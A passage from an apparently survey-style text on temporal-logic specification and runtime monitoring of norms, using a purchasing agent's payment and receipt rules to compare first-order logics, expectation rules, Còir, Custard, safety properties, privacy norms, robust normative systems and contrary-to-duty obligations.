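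The sanctions help a designer test a set of norms before adopting it. Alechina and colleagues ask, for example, whether an agent can reach a certain state without incurring any sanction, or with at most two of a given kind. They prove that answering such questions for a single agent is PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary LTL verification. To count the sanctions on a run, they use the fact that at most one instance of a norm can be outstanding from the past at any moment. A second payment before the first receipt therefore adds nothing to what the agent owes, which is the other fault in the formula for N2.

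### Telling payments apart

The receipt at step 5 clears both earlier payments because the atom *pay* carries no invoice number. First-order temporal logic can supply one, because its basic statements can contain variables. The agent has failed to file the receipt for invoice $x$ on time if:

$$\textit{close} \wedge \neg\textit{receipt}(x) \wedge \mathsf{Y}\big((\neg\textit{receipt}(x) \wedge \neg\textit{close}) \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{pay}(x)\big)$$

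A monitor can apply the update rule for "since" to each invoice separately. It stores the set of invoices that still need a receipt, rather than one bit. Suppose the three payments are for invoices 17, 18 and 19, and the receipt is for invoice 17.

| Step | Events | Invoices awaiting a receipt | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pay(17) | 17 | |
| 4 | pay(18) | 17, 18 | |
| 5 | receipt(17) | 18 | |
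| 6 | close | none | 18 |
| 7 | approve, pay(19) | 19 | |
| 8 | close | none | 19 |

The monitor now finds a violation at step 6, where the propositional formula found none.

Variables do not help if the events lack unique identifiers. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) extends a first-order temporal logic with sums, averages and other aggregates, so that it can express rules such as "a user must not withdraw more than $10,000 within 31 days". In one of its examples, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 at time 5, and another 3 at time 8. The formula gives a total of 12 instead of 15 because, without identifiers, the two withdrawals of 3 count as a single fact.

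Monitoring also needs more memory when formulas contain variables, because the number of outstanding invoices has no upper limit. In an earlier paper, *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) proved that for a restricted class of formulas, the monitor's memory is at most polynomial in the amount of data that has appeared so far. This bound is much weaker than a fixed number of bits.

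Some first-order formulas are also impossible to monitor directly because they have infinitely many answers. For example, $\neg\textit{receipt}(x)$ is true of every number that is not on a receipt. This causes no trouble in the formula for N2, where $\textit{pay}(x)$ limits the answers to invoices the agent has paid. Basin and colleagues therefore restrict their monitor to formulas whose intermediate results are all finite. In their tests, the monitor was faster than PostgreSQL, a standard database system, and slower than STREAM, a data stream processor, but within the same order of magnitude as STREAM.

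### Deadlines in days

The logic that Basin and colleagues use also gives each step $i$ a timestamp $\tau_i$, so a formula can refer to real time. The formula $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}_I} \psi$ means the same as ordinary "since", but also requires the time $\tau_i - \tau_k$ elapsed since the step $k$ at which $\psi$ was true to lie in the interval $I$.

Suppose the finance department replaces N2 with a rule that the agent must file each receipt within seven days. If timestamps are whole days, a receipt is overdue when:

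$$\textit{overdue}(x) = \neg\textit{receipt}(x) \mathbin{\mathsf{S}_{[8,\infty)}} \textit{pay}(x)$$

The formula $\textit{overdue}(x)$ means that the agent paid invoice $x$ at least eight days ago and has filed no receipt since. It stays true until the agent files the receipt. The formula $\textit{overdue}(x) \wedge \neg\mathsf{Y}\,\textit{overdue}(x)$ is true only at the first step at which the receipt is overdue.

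But the monitor evaluates formulas only when an event occurs. Suppose the agent pays invoice 19 on day 20, the books close on day 25, and the next event is on day 40. The receipt becomes overdue on day 28, but the monitor can't report this until day 40. If the event on day 40 is the late receipt itself, the monitor never reports the delay, because $\neg\textit{receipt}(19)$ is false at that step. A clock that generates an event at the start of each day solves both problems.

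### Rules that create expectations

All these formulas wait until the deadline and then look back. Cranefield's rule language instead records what the agent must do as soon as the duty arises. Its underlying logic, hyMITL±, has variables as well as time intervals. Each rule has the form "whenever $\varphi$, then $\psi$", where $\psi$ is the expectation that the monitor adds when the history satisfies $\varphi$. As a rule of this kind, N2 is:

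$$\textit{pay}(x) \rightarrow (\neg\textit{close} \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \textit{receipt}(x))$$

Matching the condition gives $x$ a value, so a payment for invoice 17 creates an expectation about invoice 17 only.

The monitor then has to keep track of a formula about events that have not happened yet. It does so by formula progression, a technique that Bacchus and Kabanza developed for TLPlan, a planning program. At each step, progression replaces the parts of the formula that the current state settles with "true" or "false", and rewrites the rest as a demand on the next state. Leaving out time intervals, the rule for "until" is:

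$$\text{progress}(\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \psi) = \text{progress}(\psi) \vee \big(\text{progress}(\varphi) \wedge (\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \psi)\big)$$

Invoice 19 is paid at step 7. There is no receipt at that step, so $\textit{receipt}(19)$ becomes false, and the books are still open, so $\neg\textit{close}$ becomes true. This leaves the original formula, $\neg\textit{close} \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \textit{receipt}(19)$, which the monitor carries to step 8. At step 8 the books close without a receipt, so $\neg\textit{close}$ and $\textit{receipt}(19)$ are both false, which makes the whole formula false. The monitor reports a violation and drops the expectation, so it doesn't report the missing receipt again at step 10.

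After each significant event, Cranefield's algorithm progresses every open expectation in this way and adjusts any relative time limits for the time that has passed. It then adds the expectations that the new state creates, evaluates old and new ones together as far as the history allows, and keeps what is left of any unsettled formula for the next state.

### The weekly-report contract

The contract from the introduction, which requires a market report every week for 52 weeks or until the customer cancels, shows what this method can do with a more complicated promise. In simplified notation, Cranefield writes the company's promise as:

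$$\downarrow_{\text{week}} w.\;\big(\textit{report due in week } w\big) \mathbin{\mathsf{W}_{[0,\,w+52\text{ weeks}]}} \textit{cancel}$$

The symbol $\downarrow_{\text{week}} w$ stores the start of the current week in the variable $w$. "Report due in week $w$" abbreviates a formula with both past and future operators. It means that if the company has not sent the report for week $w$ since that week began, it must do so before the week ends.

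As written, this formula requires only one report, because it sets $w$ once, when the customer pays, and $w$ keeps that value for the whole year. After the company has sent the report for the first week, the condition "has not sent the report for week $w$" is false at every later state, so no further report is due. To express the intended contract, the formula must store the current week again at each state, inside the "weak until", and keep the week of payment in a separate variable for the 52-week limit.

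With that correction, and with weeks that start on Monday, the contract might develop as follows:

- On Wednesday of week 1, the customer pays, which creates the expectation. The company has sent no report since Monday, so it must send one before the following Monday.
- On Friday of week 1, the company sends the report. This settles the demand for week 1, and the monitor carries the rest of the promise forward.
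- On Tuesday of week 2, the customer sends an enquiry. The company has not yet sent a report that week, so the monitor adds a demand for one before Monday of week 3.
- On Tuesday of week 3, another event occurs, and there has still been no report for week 2. The time limit has passed, so the demand is false, and so is the whole promise. The monitor reports a violation.

The monitor then drops the expectation, although the contract has 49 weeks left to run. The whole year's promise is one formula, and one missed report makes it false. A designer who wants to detect each missed report can use a rule that creates a new expectation every week:

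$$\textit{week starts} \wedge (\neg\textit{cancel} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}_{[0,\,52\text{ weeks})}} \textit{pay}) \rightarrow \textit{report due this week}$$

Here a past-time formula determines whether the contract is still in force, and the expectation covers only the next seven days. The original promise applies only at recorded states, so if nothing happened in week 2, the monitor would never check for that week's report. The event that marks the start of the week also prevents this problem.

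A rule's condition may contain future operators, as in "at some earlier step a quote arrived, and at the next step the customer paid", but the history so far must be enough to determine whether the condition holds. The grammar of Cranefield's language does not enforce this, so the designer must check it. A rule that breaks the requirement fails to apply at run time. The company and the customer may also have different clocks. Cranefield suggests using the sending time recorded in each message, which is accurate enough for a weekly deadline but does not protect against forged times. His Prolog prototype had most of these features, but it worked on a stored list of states and was not yet connected to an agent.

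### Judging expectations without hindsight

In that system, the monitoring program determined what counted as fulfilment or violation, because the logic defined neither. Cranefield and Winikoff supplied the missing definitions in *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*. An auditor with the complete record of the example history would find that $\neg\textit{close} \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \textit{receipt}$ is already true at step 2, because the agent files a receipt at step 5 and the books do not close before then. Yet it would be odd to say that the agent had met its obligation at step 2, three steps before it filed the receipt.

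Cranefield and Winikoff therefore cut the record off at the step in question. An expectation is fulfilled at that step if the shortened record is enough to show that it is true, and violated if the record is enough to show that it is false. Otherwise it stays open and progresses to the next step. For the payment at step 2, the expectation is open at steps 2, 3 and 4 and fulfilled at step 5. The verdict is the same whether a monitor follows events live or an auditor reads the record a year later.

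They implemented these definitions by extending an existing model checker, a program that determines whether a formula is true in a given model, which here is the recorded history. The program's basic algorithm takes time proportional to the product of the formula's length, the number of states and the size of the relation that orders them. If a formula uses operators that store a state in a variable, the time can grow exponentially with how deeply those operators are nested. The new logic was also propositional, so it lacked the invoice numbers and time intervals of the 2005 language.

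*Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations* (Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos, 2011) showed that rules could also refer to the fulfilment or violation of other rules. In its library example, one rule expects a borrower to return a book on time, and a second expects a fine if the borrower violates the first. Such references don't create circular dependencies on the future, because the history so far always determines whether someone has violated a rule. Other examples in the paper include an agent that pays its bills only on the last possible day, and one that is willing to risk a violation except when the boss is in the office.

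### Event calculus, Còir and Custard

The event calculus, which Artikis and Sergot used for NetBill, also handles variables and real time. *Run-time Verification of MSMAS Norms Using Event Calculus*, by Elakehal, Montali and Padget, uses it to monitor business systems. Each triggering event creates a new instance of a norm, labelled with the time of the trigger. Each instance is pending, satisfied or violated. A norm can set both a minimum and a maximum delay. For example, a norm can require the system to enrol a user between 10 and 50 time units after collecting the user's data.

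For N2, the payments at steps 2 and 4 would therefore create two separate instances. However, in the rule that Elakehal and colleagues give for this type of norm, completing the required activity satisfies every pending instance whose minimum delay has passed, so one receipt would satisfy both instances unless the rule also compared invoice numbers. A violated instance stays violated permanently, so a late receipt does not change the record.

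Còir is a language for norms with an activation condition, an expiration condition, a goal and, for obligations, a deadline. Norms can include counts, and one norm can take effect when an agent violates another. The designer can also choose whether an obligation ends when an agent violates it. In one test scenario, exactly one of a coast guard's aircraft and boats had to intercept each intruder. The designers wrote this as an obligation whose goal was that the number of interceptors equal one. A model checker found a history in which two aircraft intercepted the same boat without a violation. The obligation had ended as soon as the first aircraft reached the boat, so nothing prevented a second from joining it. The designers needed an obligation to send at least one interceptor and a separate prohibition on sending more than one.

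Real-time deadlines make this kind of checking harder because a clock that never stops gives the system infinitely many states, and a model checker can't examine them all. Còir replaces the clock with a countdown timer for each obligation, which makes the number of states finite.

*Custard*, by Chopra and Singh, presents a language of the same name for norms that are evaluated over the tables of a database. Every event has a key, such as a request number, that links it to related events, so a receipt could refer to exactly one payment. Norms can set deadlines in days, count events and refer to other norms. In the main example, the provider of a service that stores health records online prohibits outside parties from forwarding patients' data. If a party forwards data more than twice in a year, the provider must declare that party out of compliance.

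Chopra and Singh proved that once Custard has determined that an event or a violation has occurred, it never reverses that result. This is valuable in a dispute between businesses, but it makes rules about revocation harder to write. One of their norms commits the provider to give a third party access within a day if the patient has allowed it and has not revoked the permission. Because the norm sets no time limit for the revocation, the patient might always revoke later, so by their definitions the condition "allowed and not revoked" occurs only at an infinitely distant time. The database queries return only events dated before the present, so they could never report the provider for breaking this commitment. A limit on the revocation, such as one day after the patient's permission, would avoid the problem. The past-time formula $\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{allow}$ needs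 no limit because its value can change from one step to the next.

Custard translates each norm into SQL queries. For one four-line authorization, the query for just one state is more than sixty lines of nested SQL. The authorization requires a wait of at least one day between a request and data access, but the printed query checks for a wait of zero days. A reader could easily miss such an error in a query that long.

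The following table compares these notations with propositional past-time logic, whose monitors need only one bit per temporal operator.

| Notation | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| First-order past-time logic (Basin and colleagues) | Invoice numbers, days, totals | Memory can grow with the data, and some formulas are impossible to monitor |
| hyMITL± (Cranefield) | Invoice numbers, days, promises about the future | The monitor stores a history and a list of formulas, and an unsuitable rule fails at run time |
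| Logic of expectations (Cranefield and Winikoff) | Definitions of fulfilment and violation within the logic | Checking takes longer as the record grows, with no invoice numbers or days |
| Event calculus (Elakehal and colleagues) | A separate norm instance for each trigger, minimum and maximum delays | The monitor keeps a record for every instance |
| Còir | Variables, counting, deadlines, norms triggered by violations | Real time makes the number of states infinite unless timers replace the clock |
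| Custard (Chopra and Singh) | Database keys, days, counting, norms about norms | Long queries, and revocations need time limits |

Norms about other norms can be written in the same notation. The violation formula for N2 is an ordinary past-time formula, so it can be part of another one. If $V$ is that formula, then $\textit{pay} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\mathsf{P}\,V$ is the violation formula for the rule "make no more payments after missing a receipt". But propositional logic has no way to refer to N2 by name, so if the finance department changes N2, someone has to find and change every formula that contains a copy of its violation formula.

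## What it means to comply

A violation formula is true or false at one step of one history, but questions about compliance usually cover more than that. An auditor asks whether a finished record complies, an operator asks whether the running system has complied so far, and a designer asks whether every run the system could produce complies. Each question requires a different method, and the methods differ in how much computation they need.

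| Question | Method | What it needs | Cost for a past-time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this record comply? | Audit | A complete log | Time proportional to the length of the log times the length of the formula |
| Has the running system complied so far? | Monitoring | Events as they occur | Time proportional to the length of the formula at each event, and one stored bit per temporal operator |
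| Do all possible runs comply? | Model checking | A model of the whole system | Time proportional to the size of the model, but up to exponential in the number of temporal operators |

An auditor can run the monitor's program over a stored log. A model checker must also check each state with every combination of stored bits the system could have on reaching it. N1 needs one bit, so there are at most two cases per state. With ten separate copies of N1, there can be 1,024. The size of the model itself is often a bigger problem, because twenty agents with ten internal states each have $10^{20}$ joint states.

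The three methods can give different answers about the same system. If the example record had ended at step 3, an auditor would have found no breach and a monitor would have reported none. A model checker would still find that the system does not comply, because the agent is able to pay at step 4, after the revocation. When a model checker finds that a system complies, the result covers every future record only if the model matches the system, and in an open system nobody has the agents' code to build that model from.

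### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

A monitor can report a breach only if a finite history is enough to establish it. A history is a *bad prefix* of a requirement if every run that begins with it breaks the requirement. The first four steps of the example are a bad prefix of N1, since no later event can undo the payment at step 4.

A *safety property* is a requirement whose violations all begin with a bad prefix, which is a finite history that no continuation can make compliant. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) describes safety this way. A *liveness property* has no bad prefixes, so every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it.

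"File a receipt eventually", or $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{receipt}$, is a liveness property. An agent that has filed nothing for ten years could still file a receipt tomorrow, so no finite record can prove a breach. If the norm is instead "file a receipt before the books close", the breach is final once the books close without a receipt, and the monitor can report it.

An agent that never files a receipt breaks N2 only if the books close, so the agent should have no way to postpone the closing. Cranefield's version of N2, $\neg\textit{close} \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \textit{receipt}$, uses "until" instead of "weak until", which adds the requirement that a receipt is eventually filed. No monitor can check that requirement, because a run in which neither event ever occurs breaks the formula without having a bad prefix. The formula is therefore not a safety property.

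Designers can recognise many safety properties from their syntax. A formula states a safety property if it contains no "until" and no "eventually" once every "not" has been moved inwards to apply only to atoms. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) credits the proof to Sistla and also reports the converse, that every safety property expressible in LTL has an equivalent formula of this kind.

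### Why past-time rules cover every safety property

More importantly here, the same paper also characterises the safety properties expressible in LTL as exactly those expressible as $\mathsf{G}\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a past-time formula. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (2025) credits this way of specifying safety to Manna and Pnueli.

$\mathsf{G}\alpha$ always defines a safety property. If a run breaks it, $\alpha$ is false at some step $i$. Because the truth of $\alpha$ at step $i$ depends only on the history up to $i$, every other run with that history also breaks the rule, so the history is a bad prefix.

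For the converse, take any LTL formula $\varphi$ that states a safety property. We need a past-time formula that is true at the end of a history exactly when the history is not a bad prefix of $\varphi$. Start with $\mathsf{P}(\neg\mathsf{Y}\top \wedge \varphi)$, which is true at any step if and only if $\varphi$ was true at the first step. This formula mixes past and future. Gabbay's separation theorem allows us to rewrite it as

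$$(\alpha_1 \wedge \beta_1) \vee \dots \vee (\alpha_n \wedge \beta_n)$$

where each $\alpha_j$ is about the past and present only, and each $\beta_j$ is about later steps only. Some of the $\beta_j$ may be contradictions, which no future can make true. Delete those pairs, and let $\alpha$ be the disjunction of the remaining $\alpha_j$. Then $\alpha$ is true now exactly when some continuation satisfies $\varphi$. Since $\varphi$ states a safety property, a run satisfies it if and only if none of its histories is a bad prefix, which is what $\mathsf{G}\alpha$ requires.

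The two receipt rules show the construction at work. Suppose the agent paid just before the record began. For the rule with a deadline, $\neg\textit{close} \mathbin{\mathsf{W}} \textit{receipt}$, the separated formula is

$$\mathsf{P}(\textit{receipt} \wedge \neg\mathsf{Y}\mathsf{P}\,\textit{close}) \;\vee\; \big(\mathsf{H}\neg\textit{close} \wedge \mathsf{X}(\neg\textit{close} \mathbin{\mathsf{W}} \textit{receipt})\big)$$

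The future part is satisfiable, so we drop it and keep $\alpha = \mathsf{P}(\textit{receipt} \wedge \neg\mathsf{Y}\mathsf{P}\,\textit{close}) \vee \mathsf{H}\neg\textit{close}$. This formula is true if either the agent filed a receipt with no earlier close, or the books have not closed yet. If the books close first, $\alpha$ becomes false and stays false.

For $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{receipt}$, the separated formula is $\mathsf{P}\,\textit{receipt} \vee \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,\textit{receipt}$. The second part places no condition on the past, so its $\alpha_j$ is $\top$. This makes $\alpha$ true in every history, so the rule $\mathsf{G}\alpha$ forbids nothing.

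Designers have alternatives to using only past operators. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* reports that LTL on finite traces can also express all of these safety properties, if the formula must hold for every non-empty finite prefix of the run. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* argues that its language, which combines past operators with restricted future ones, is more natural than $\mathsf{G}\alpha$.

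### Violated, satisfied or not yet known

A monitor that checks a requirement on a whole run gives one of three verdicts. The requirement is *violated* if no continuation of the history satisfies it, and *satisfied* if every continuation does. Otherwise the verdict is *not yet known*. Here are the verdicts on four requirements over the eight steps of the example.

| Requirement | Formula | Verdict |
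|---|---|---|
| N1 at every step | $\mathsf{G}(\textit{pay} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve}))$ | Not yet known until step 3, violated from step 4 |
| N2 at every step | $\mathsf{G}(\textit{pay} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{close} \mathbin{\mathsf{W}} \textit{receipt}))$ | Not yet known until step 7, violated from step 8 |
| File at least one receipt | $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{receipt}$ | Not yet known until step 4, satisfied from step 5 |
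| File a receipt after every payment, with no deadline | $\mathsf{G}(\textit{pay} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\textit{receipt})$ | Not yet known at every step |

N1 never receives the verdict "satisfied", however well the agent behaves, because the agent could still make an unauthorised payment later. An operator who sees no alarm can therefore conclude only that the agent has complied so far. Cranefield and Winikoff's monitor can report that an agent has fulfilled an expectation, but that expectation concerns a single payment and its receipt rather than the standing rule.

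No history is ever enough to determine whether the last requirement in the table is met, so monitoring it is useless. A requirement is *monitorable* if every history has at least one continuation that produces a definite verdict. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, classifies $\mathsf{G}p$, $\mathsf{F}p$ and $p \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} r$ as monitorable, but not $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$ ("$p$ again and again").

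A rule can be monitorable even if a monitor can never detect a breach of it. The notes also classify $\mathsf{F}p \vee \mathsf{G}r$ as monitorable, although it is not a safety property. One rule of this form is "either file a receipt at some point or never pay". Filing a receipt establishes compliance, but no finite history establishes a breach, however often the agent has paid, because the agent could still file a receipt later. Someone who wants to detect misconduct should therefore check that the rule has bad prefixes, not just that it is monitorable.

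These classifications assume that any sequence of events can occur. A monitor that has a model of the system can sometimes reach a verdict earlier. Suppose the accounting software permanently locks a purchase record after ninety days. If no receipt has been filed by then, none can be, so a monitor whose model includes the lock can report a breach of "file a receipt eventually".

### Privacy norms

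Laws on personal data contain many rules about what must happen before or after a disclosure. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) uses temporal logic to state such rules. It builds on contextual integrity, an account of privacy that co-author Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, had already developed. Under this account, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the context. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

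A norm in Barth and colleagues' framework refers to the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about and the type of information, and it can add conditions on past and future actions. A message complies if at least one positive norm allows it and it meets the conditions of every negative norm that applies. Barth and colleagues applied the framework to three American laws: HIPAA on health records, COPPA on children's data online, and GLBA on financial data.

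Some of these conditions look like N1. A rule that a website may collect a child's data only if a parent has consented, and has not withdrawn consent since, is the purchasing rule with different atoms. Others look forward. Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, gives an example from GLBA: a bank that shares a customer's data with an unaffiliated company must notify the customer, but it may do so before or after sharing. For one customer and one disclosure, this is

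$$\textit{share} \rightarrow (\mathsf{P}\,\textit{notify} \vee \mathsf{F}\,\textit{notify})$$

If the bank has already sent the notice, the monitor can confirm compliance at once. If it hasn't, the rule becomes a duty without a deadline, so no monitor can detect a violation.

According to Datta, later work expressed all of the HIPAA and GLBA privacy rules in logic and found that their structure largely follows this pattern of sender, recipient, subject and condition. The laws also restrict the purposes for which an organisation may use data, which the original norms did not cover. Some conditions depend on beliefs that logs do not record, so observation is incomplete. Company policies fit the pattern less well. Datta reports that Microsoft deployed a compliance checker on the systems behind Bing, where the policies were quite far from norms of this kind and dealt mainly with which data types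 a program could use for which purpose.

### Weak and strong compliance

A disclosure can meet every condition that applies today and still create a duty the sender will be unable to perform. Barth and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of compliance. An action complies *weakly* if it meets all present conditions, given the history. It complies *strongly* if some continuation also exists in which the agent meets all its future duties without breaking any norm.

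The purchasing agent can show how the two come apart. Suppose the company adds a rule against fraudulent paperwork:

- N3: do not file a receipt from a supplier after the company has struck that supplier off its register.

As a formula, this is $\textit{receipt} \rightarrow \neg\mathsf{P}\,\textit{strike}$. Suppose also that there is only one supplier, the company never restores a supplier to the register, and the books always close eventually.

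| Step | Events | Present conditions met? | Can the agent still meet its duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | yes | yes |
| 2 | strike | yes | yes: no receipt is due |
| 3 | pay | yes: the approval is in force | **no**: a receipt is due, but N3 forbids it |
| 4 | close | yes: the agent does nothing | **no**: N2 is broken |

The agent complies weakly at every step. N1 allows the payment at step 3 because the manager never revoked the approval, and N3 does not cover payments. After step 3, however, the agent must either file the receipt and break N3 or let the books close and break N2. A guard that looks ahead could have blocked the payment.

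A history complies strongly exactly when it is not a bad prefix of all the norms taken together. The separation argument therefore shows that, for propositional norms, a past-time formula can also express strong compliance. In this example, the designer can add one rule against paying a supplier that the company has struck off and another against striking off a supplier while a receipt is outstanding. Finding such rules takes more work than checking present conditions, because deciding whether an LTL formula has any satisfying continuation is PSPACE-complete in general.

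The second of those rules constrains the company, not the agent, which points to a weakness of strong compliance. Suppose the agent pays and the company strikes off the supplier one step later. The payment complied strongly, because at that moment there was a continuation in which the supplier stayed on the register long enough for the agent to file the receipt. Strong compliance requires only one such continuation, even if it depends on others' cooperation. A stricter condition would guarantee that the agent can do its duty whatever others do.

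### When the policy is at fault

If the agent in the table fails to file its receipt, a monitor will report that the agent violated N2, even though filing the receipt would have broken N3. Chowdhury (2013), in *Formally Ensuring the Permissibility of Obligations in Security and Privacy Policies*, points out that existing compliance checkers could not tell whether a user failed to perform a duty through carelessness or because the policy forbade it.

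Chowdhury's remedy is to check in advance that the policy has the ∆-property, the dissertation's term for when every weakly compliant action is also strongly compliant. Anyone who respects the present conditions can then always meet the resulting duties, so a missed duty is not caused by the policy. The company's three rules lack this property, as the payment at step 3 shows.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary policy has the ∆-property. Chowdhury's policies are written in first-order temporal logic, in which a set of norms can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proof adds one norm that creates a duty when the machine reaches its final state and another that forbids performing that duty. The policy then has the ∆-property only if the machine never reaches its final state, and whether a machine reaches its final state is undecidable in general.

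Chowdhury therefore developed a partly automated method that works under certain restrictions. It cuts the policy down to the norms relevant to a given duty, then uses a theorem that limits the size of the model the checker has to examine. Chowdhury used it to verify that a formal version of the HIPAA privacy rule has the ∆-property. This is reassuring about the law's design, but the result applies to Chowdhury's interpretation of the legal text, and another formalisation might not have the property.

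The dissertation also considers an organisation's own access rules, under which performing one duty can create another. For example, filing a receipt might oblige a manager to review it, and the review might oblige someone else to archive it. Deciding whether the rules authorise every duty in such a chain is NP-hard in the general case, so no known algorithm is fast on all inputs. Chowdhury gives a decision procedure for several restricted kinds of chain.

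### Whose compliance matters

Designers adopt norms to achieve goals, such as accurate accounts or fair access to a printer. *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) introduced Normative Temporal Logic to connect norms with such goals. It is based on CTL, a temporal logic for expressing what holds on all paths, or on some path, from a state. It replaces "on all paths" with "obligatory in normative system $\eta$" and "on some path" with "permitted in normative system $\eta$".

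A normative system here is a set of forbidden transitions between states. An outcome is obligatory if it holds on every path that avoids those transitions, meaning that universal compliance guarantees it. Because each operator refers to a normative system, a designer can compare two normative systems within one formula. Representing N1 this way requires states that record whether an approval is in force. Model checking ranges from P-complete, which means it takes polynomial time, to ExpTime-hard, depending on whether the input lists every state or describes the model symbolically, and on whether it specifies the normative systems named in the formula.

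In practice, some agents will not comply. A message about the rules may get lost, an agent may gain by ignoring them, or a virus may take over a program. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, asked which agents, or how many, have to comply for the system to reach its goal anyway. Let $K$ be the model and $\eta \restriction C$ the part of $\eta$ that applies to the agents in a group $C$. Write $K \dagger \eta$ for the model without the transitions that $\eta$ forbids. The group $C$ is *sufficient* for a goal $\varphi$ if the goal is met whenever its members comply, whoever else joins them:

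$$K \dagger (\eta \restriction C') \models \varphi \quad \text{for every group } C' \text{ that contains } C$$

A group is *necessary* if the goal is met only when all its members comply.

The paper's example is a conference with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent $a$ needs the printer and a PC, $b$ needs the printer and a scanner, $c$ needs a scanner and a PC, and $d$ needs only a scanner. The norm requires each agent to release its equipment once it has held everything it needs at the same time. The goal is for every agent to get all it needs again and again.

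If either $a$ or $b$ ignores the norm, it can keep the printer forever and the other will never be able to work. Compliance by both is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient, because $c$ and $d could each keep a scanner and leave none for $b$. It becomes sufficient if either $c$ or $d$ complies too. Ågotnes and colleagues define *resilience* as the largest number $k$ such that any $k$ agents can ignore the norm without defeating the goal.

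| Situation | Necessary agents | Smallest sufficient groups | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents, needs as above | $a$ and $b$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ and $\{a,b,d\}$ | 0 |
| $a$ has left | none | any two of $b$, $c$ and $d$ | 1 |
| All four agents, each needing only a PC | none | any two | 2 |

The resilience in the first row is 0 because, although the system can tolerate the loss of $c$ or $d$, a single defection by another agent can defeat the goal. The goal "nobody ever makes an unauthorised payment" also has resilience 0, because every agent with access to the account is necessary for it.

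Checking whether a group is sufficient is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for all cases. The difficulty comes from goals that require something to remain *possible*. Compliance by agents outside the group removes more transitions from the model, and may remove the only path to the desired outcome. This extra compliance can't harm goals that concern all paths, such as the one about unauthorised payments, so for those goals one need only test the case in which the group alone complies, which takes polynomial time. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, designing a norm for which a given group will be sufficient is harder than checking an existing one.

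Sometimes it matters which agents comply, not just how many. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. They extend CTL with operators that can state such conditions on who complies. The resulting logic cannot describe a group that follows the rules for three steps and then leaves the job to another group, because an agent that has started to comply can never stop. They contrast their approach with a logic by French and others, which counts forbidden steps instead of disobedient agents and tests whether a result would still hold if one such step occurred.

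## Violation, repair and permission

An agent that breaks a norm usually remains bound by it. After the unauthorised payment at step 4, the purchasing agent must still obey N1, and it may also have a new duty, such as recovering the money. By contrast, the temporal constraint $\mathsf{G}(\textit{pay} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve}))$ is false of every run that contains that payment, whatever the agent does afterwards. Critics of temporal logic conclude from this difference that its formulas cannot represent norms.

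Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, compare norms with defaults such as "birds fly". Learning that Tweety the bird does not fly cancels the default for Tweety, but violating an obligation does not cancel it. They also argue that it must be possible to violate a norm, since "kill or do not kill" gives nobody a reason to act.

Violation formulas resolve part of this objection. The formula for N1 marks every unauthorised payment, not just the first, so N1 stays in force after a breach. Duties that arise from a breach are harder to represent, as are permissions on which other rules depend.

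### Duties that arise from a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies because someone has broken another norm. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds an example in Article 20, which requires providers to correct systems that do not conform to the Act. Some duties in the Act also depend on the past, because they arise when a requirement that was once met is no longer met. If $m$ means that the requirement is met, the past-time formula for "no longer met" is $\neg m \wedge \mathsf{P}\,m$.

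The best-known puzzle about such duties is the "gentle murder", which Forrester published in 1984. It has two norms, one forbidding killing and the other requiring anyone who kills to kill gently. If someone kills, the second norm makes it obligatory for them to kill gently. In standard deontic logic, the most widely studied logic of obligation, anything that follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory. Killing gently implies killing, so the murderer ought to kill. But the first norm forbids killing, and in this logic it is a contradiction for an act to be both obligatory and forbidden.

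The two norms cause no contradiction as violation formulas, which are $\textit{kill}$ and $\textit{kill} \wedge \neg\textit{gentle}$. A gentle murderer makes only the first formula true, and a brutal one makes both true. The difficulty returns if a designer has to combine the norms into one requirement for the whole run. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that either way of combining them loses one of the norms:

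- *Full compliance* means breaking neither norm. The requirement $\mathsf{G}\neg\textit{kill} \wedge \mathsf{G}(\textit{kill} \rightarrow \textit{gentle})$ is equivalent to $\mathsf{G}\neg\textit{kill}$, so the second norm has no effect.
- *Weak compliance* means that whenever a run breaks a norm, it meets the contrary-to-duty obligation that results. (Barth and colleagues use "weak compliance" in a different sense.) The requirement is then only $\mathsf{G}(\textit{kill} \rightarrow \textit{gentle})$, which allows any number of gentle murders.

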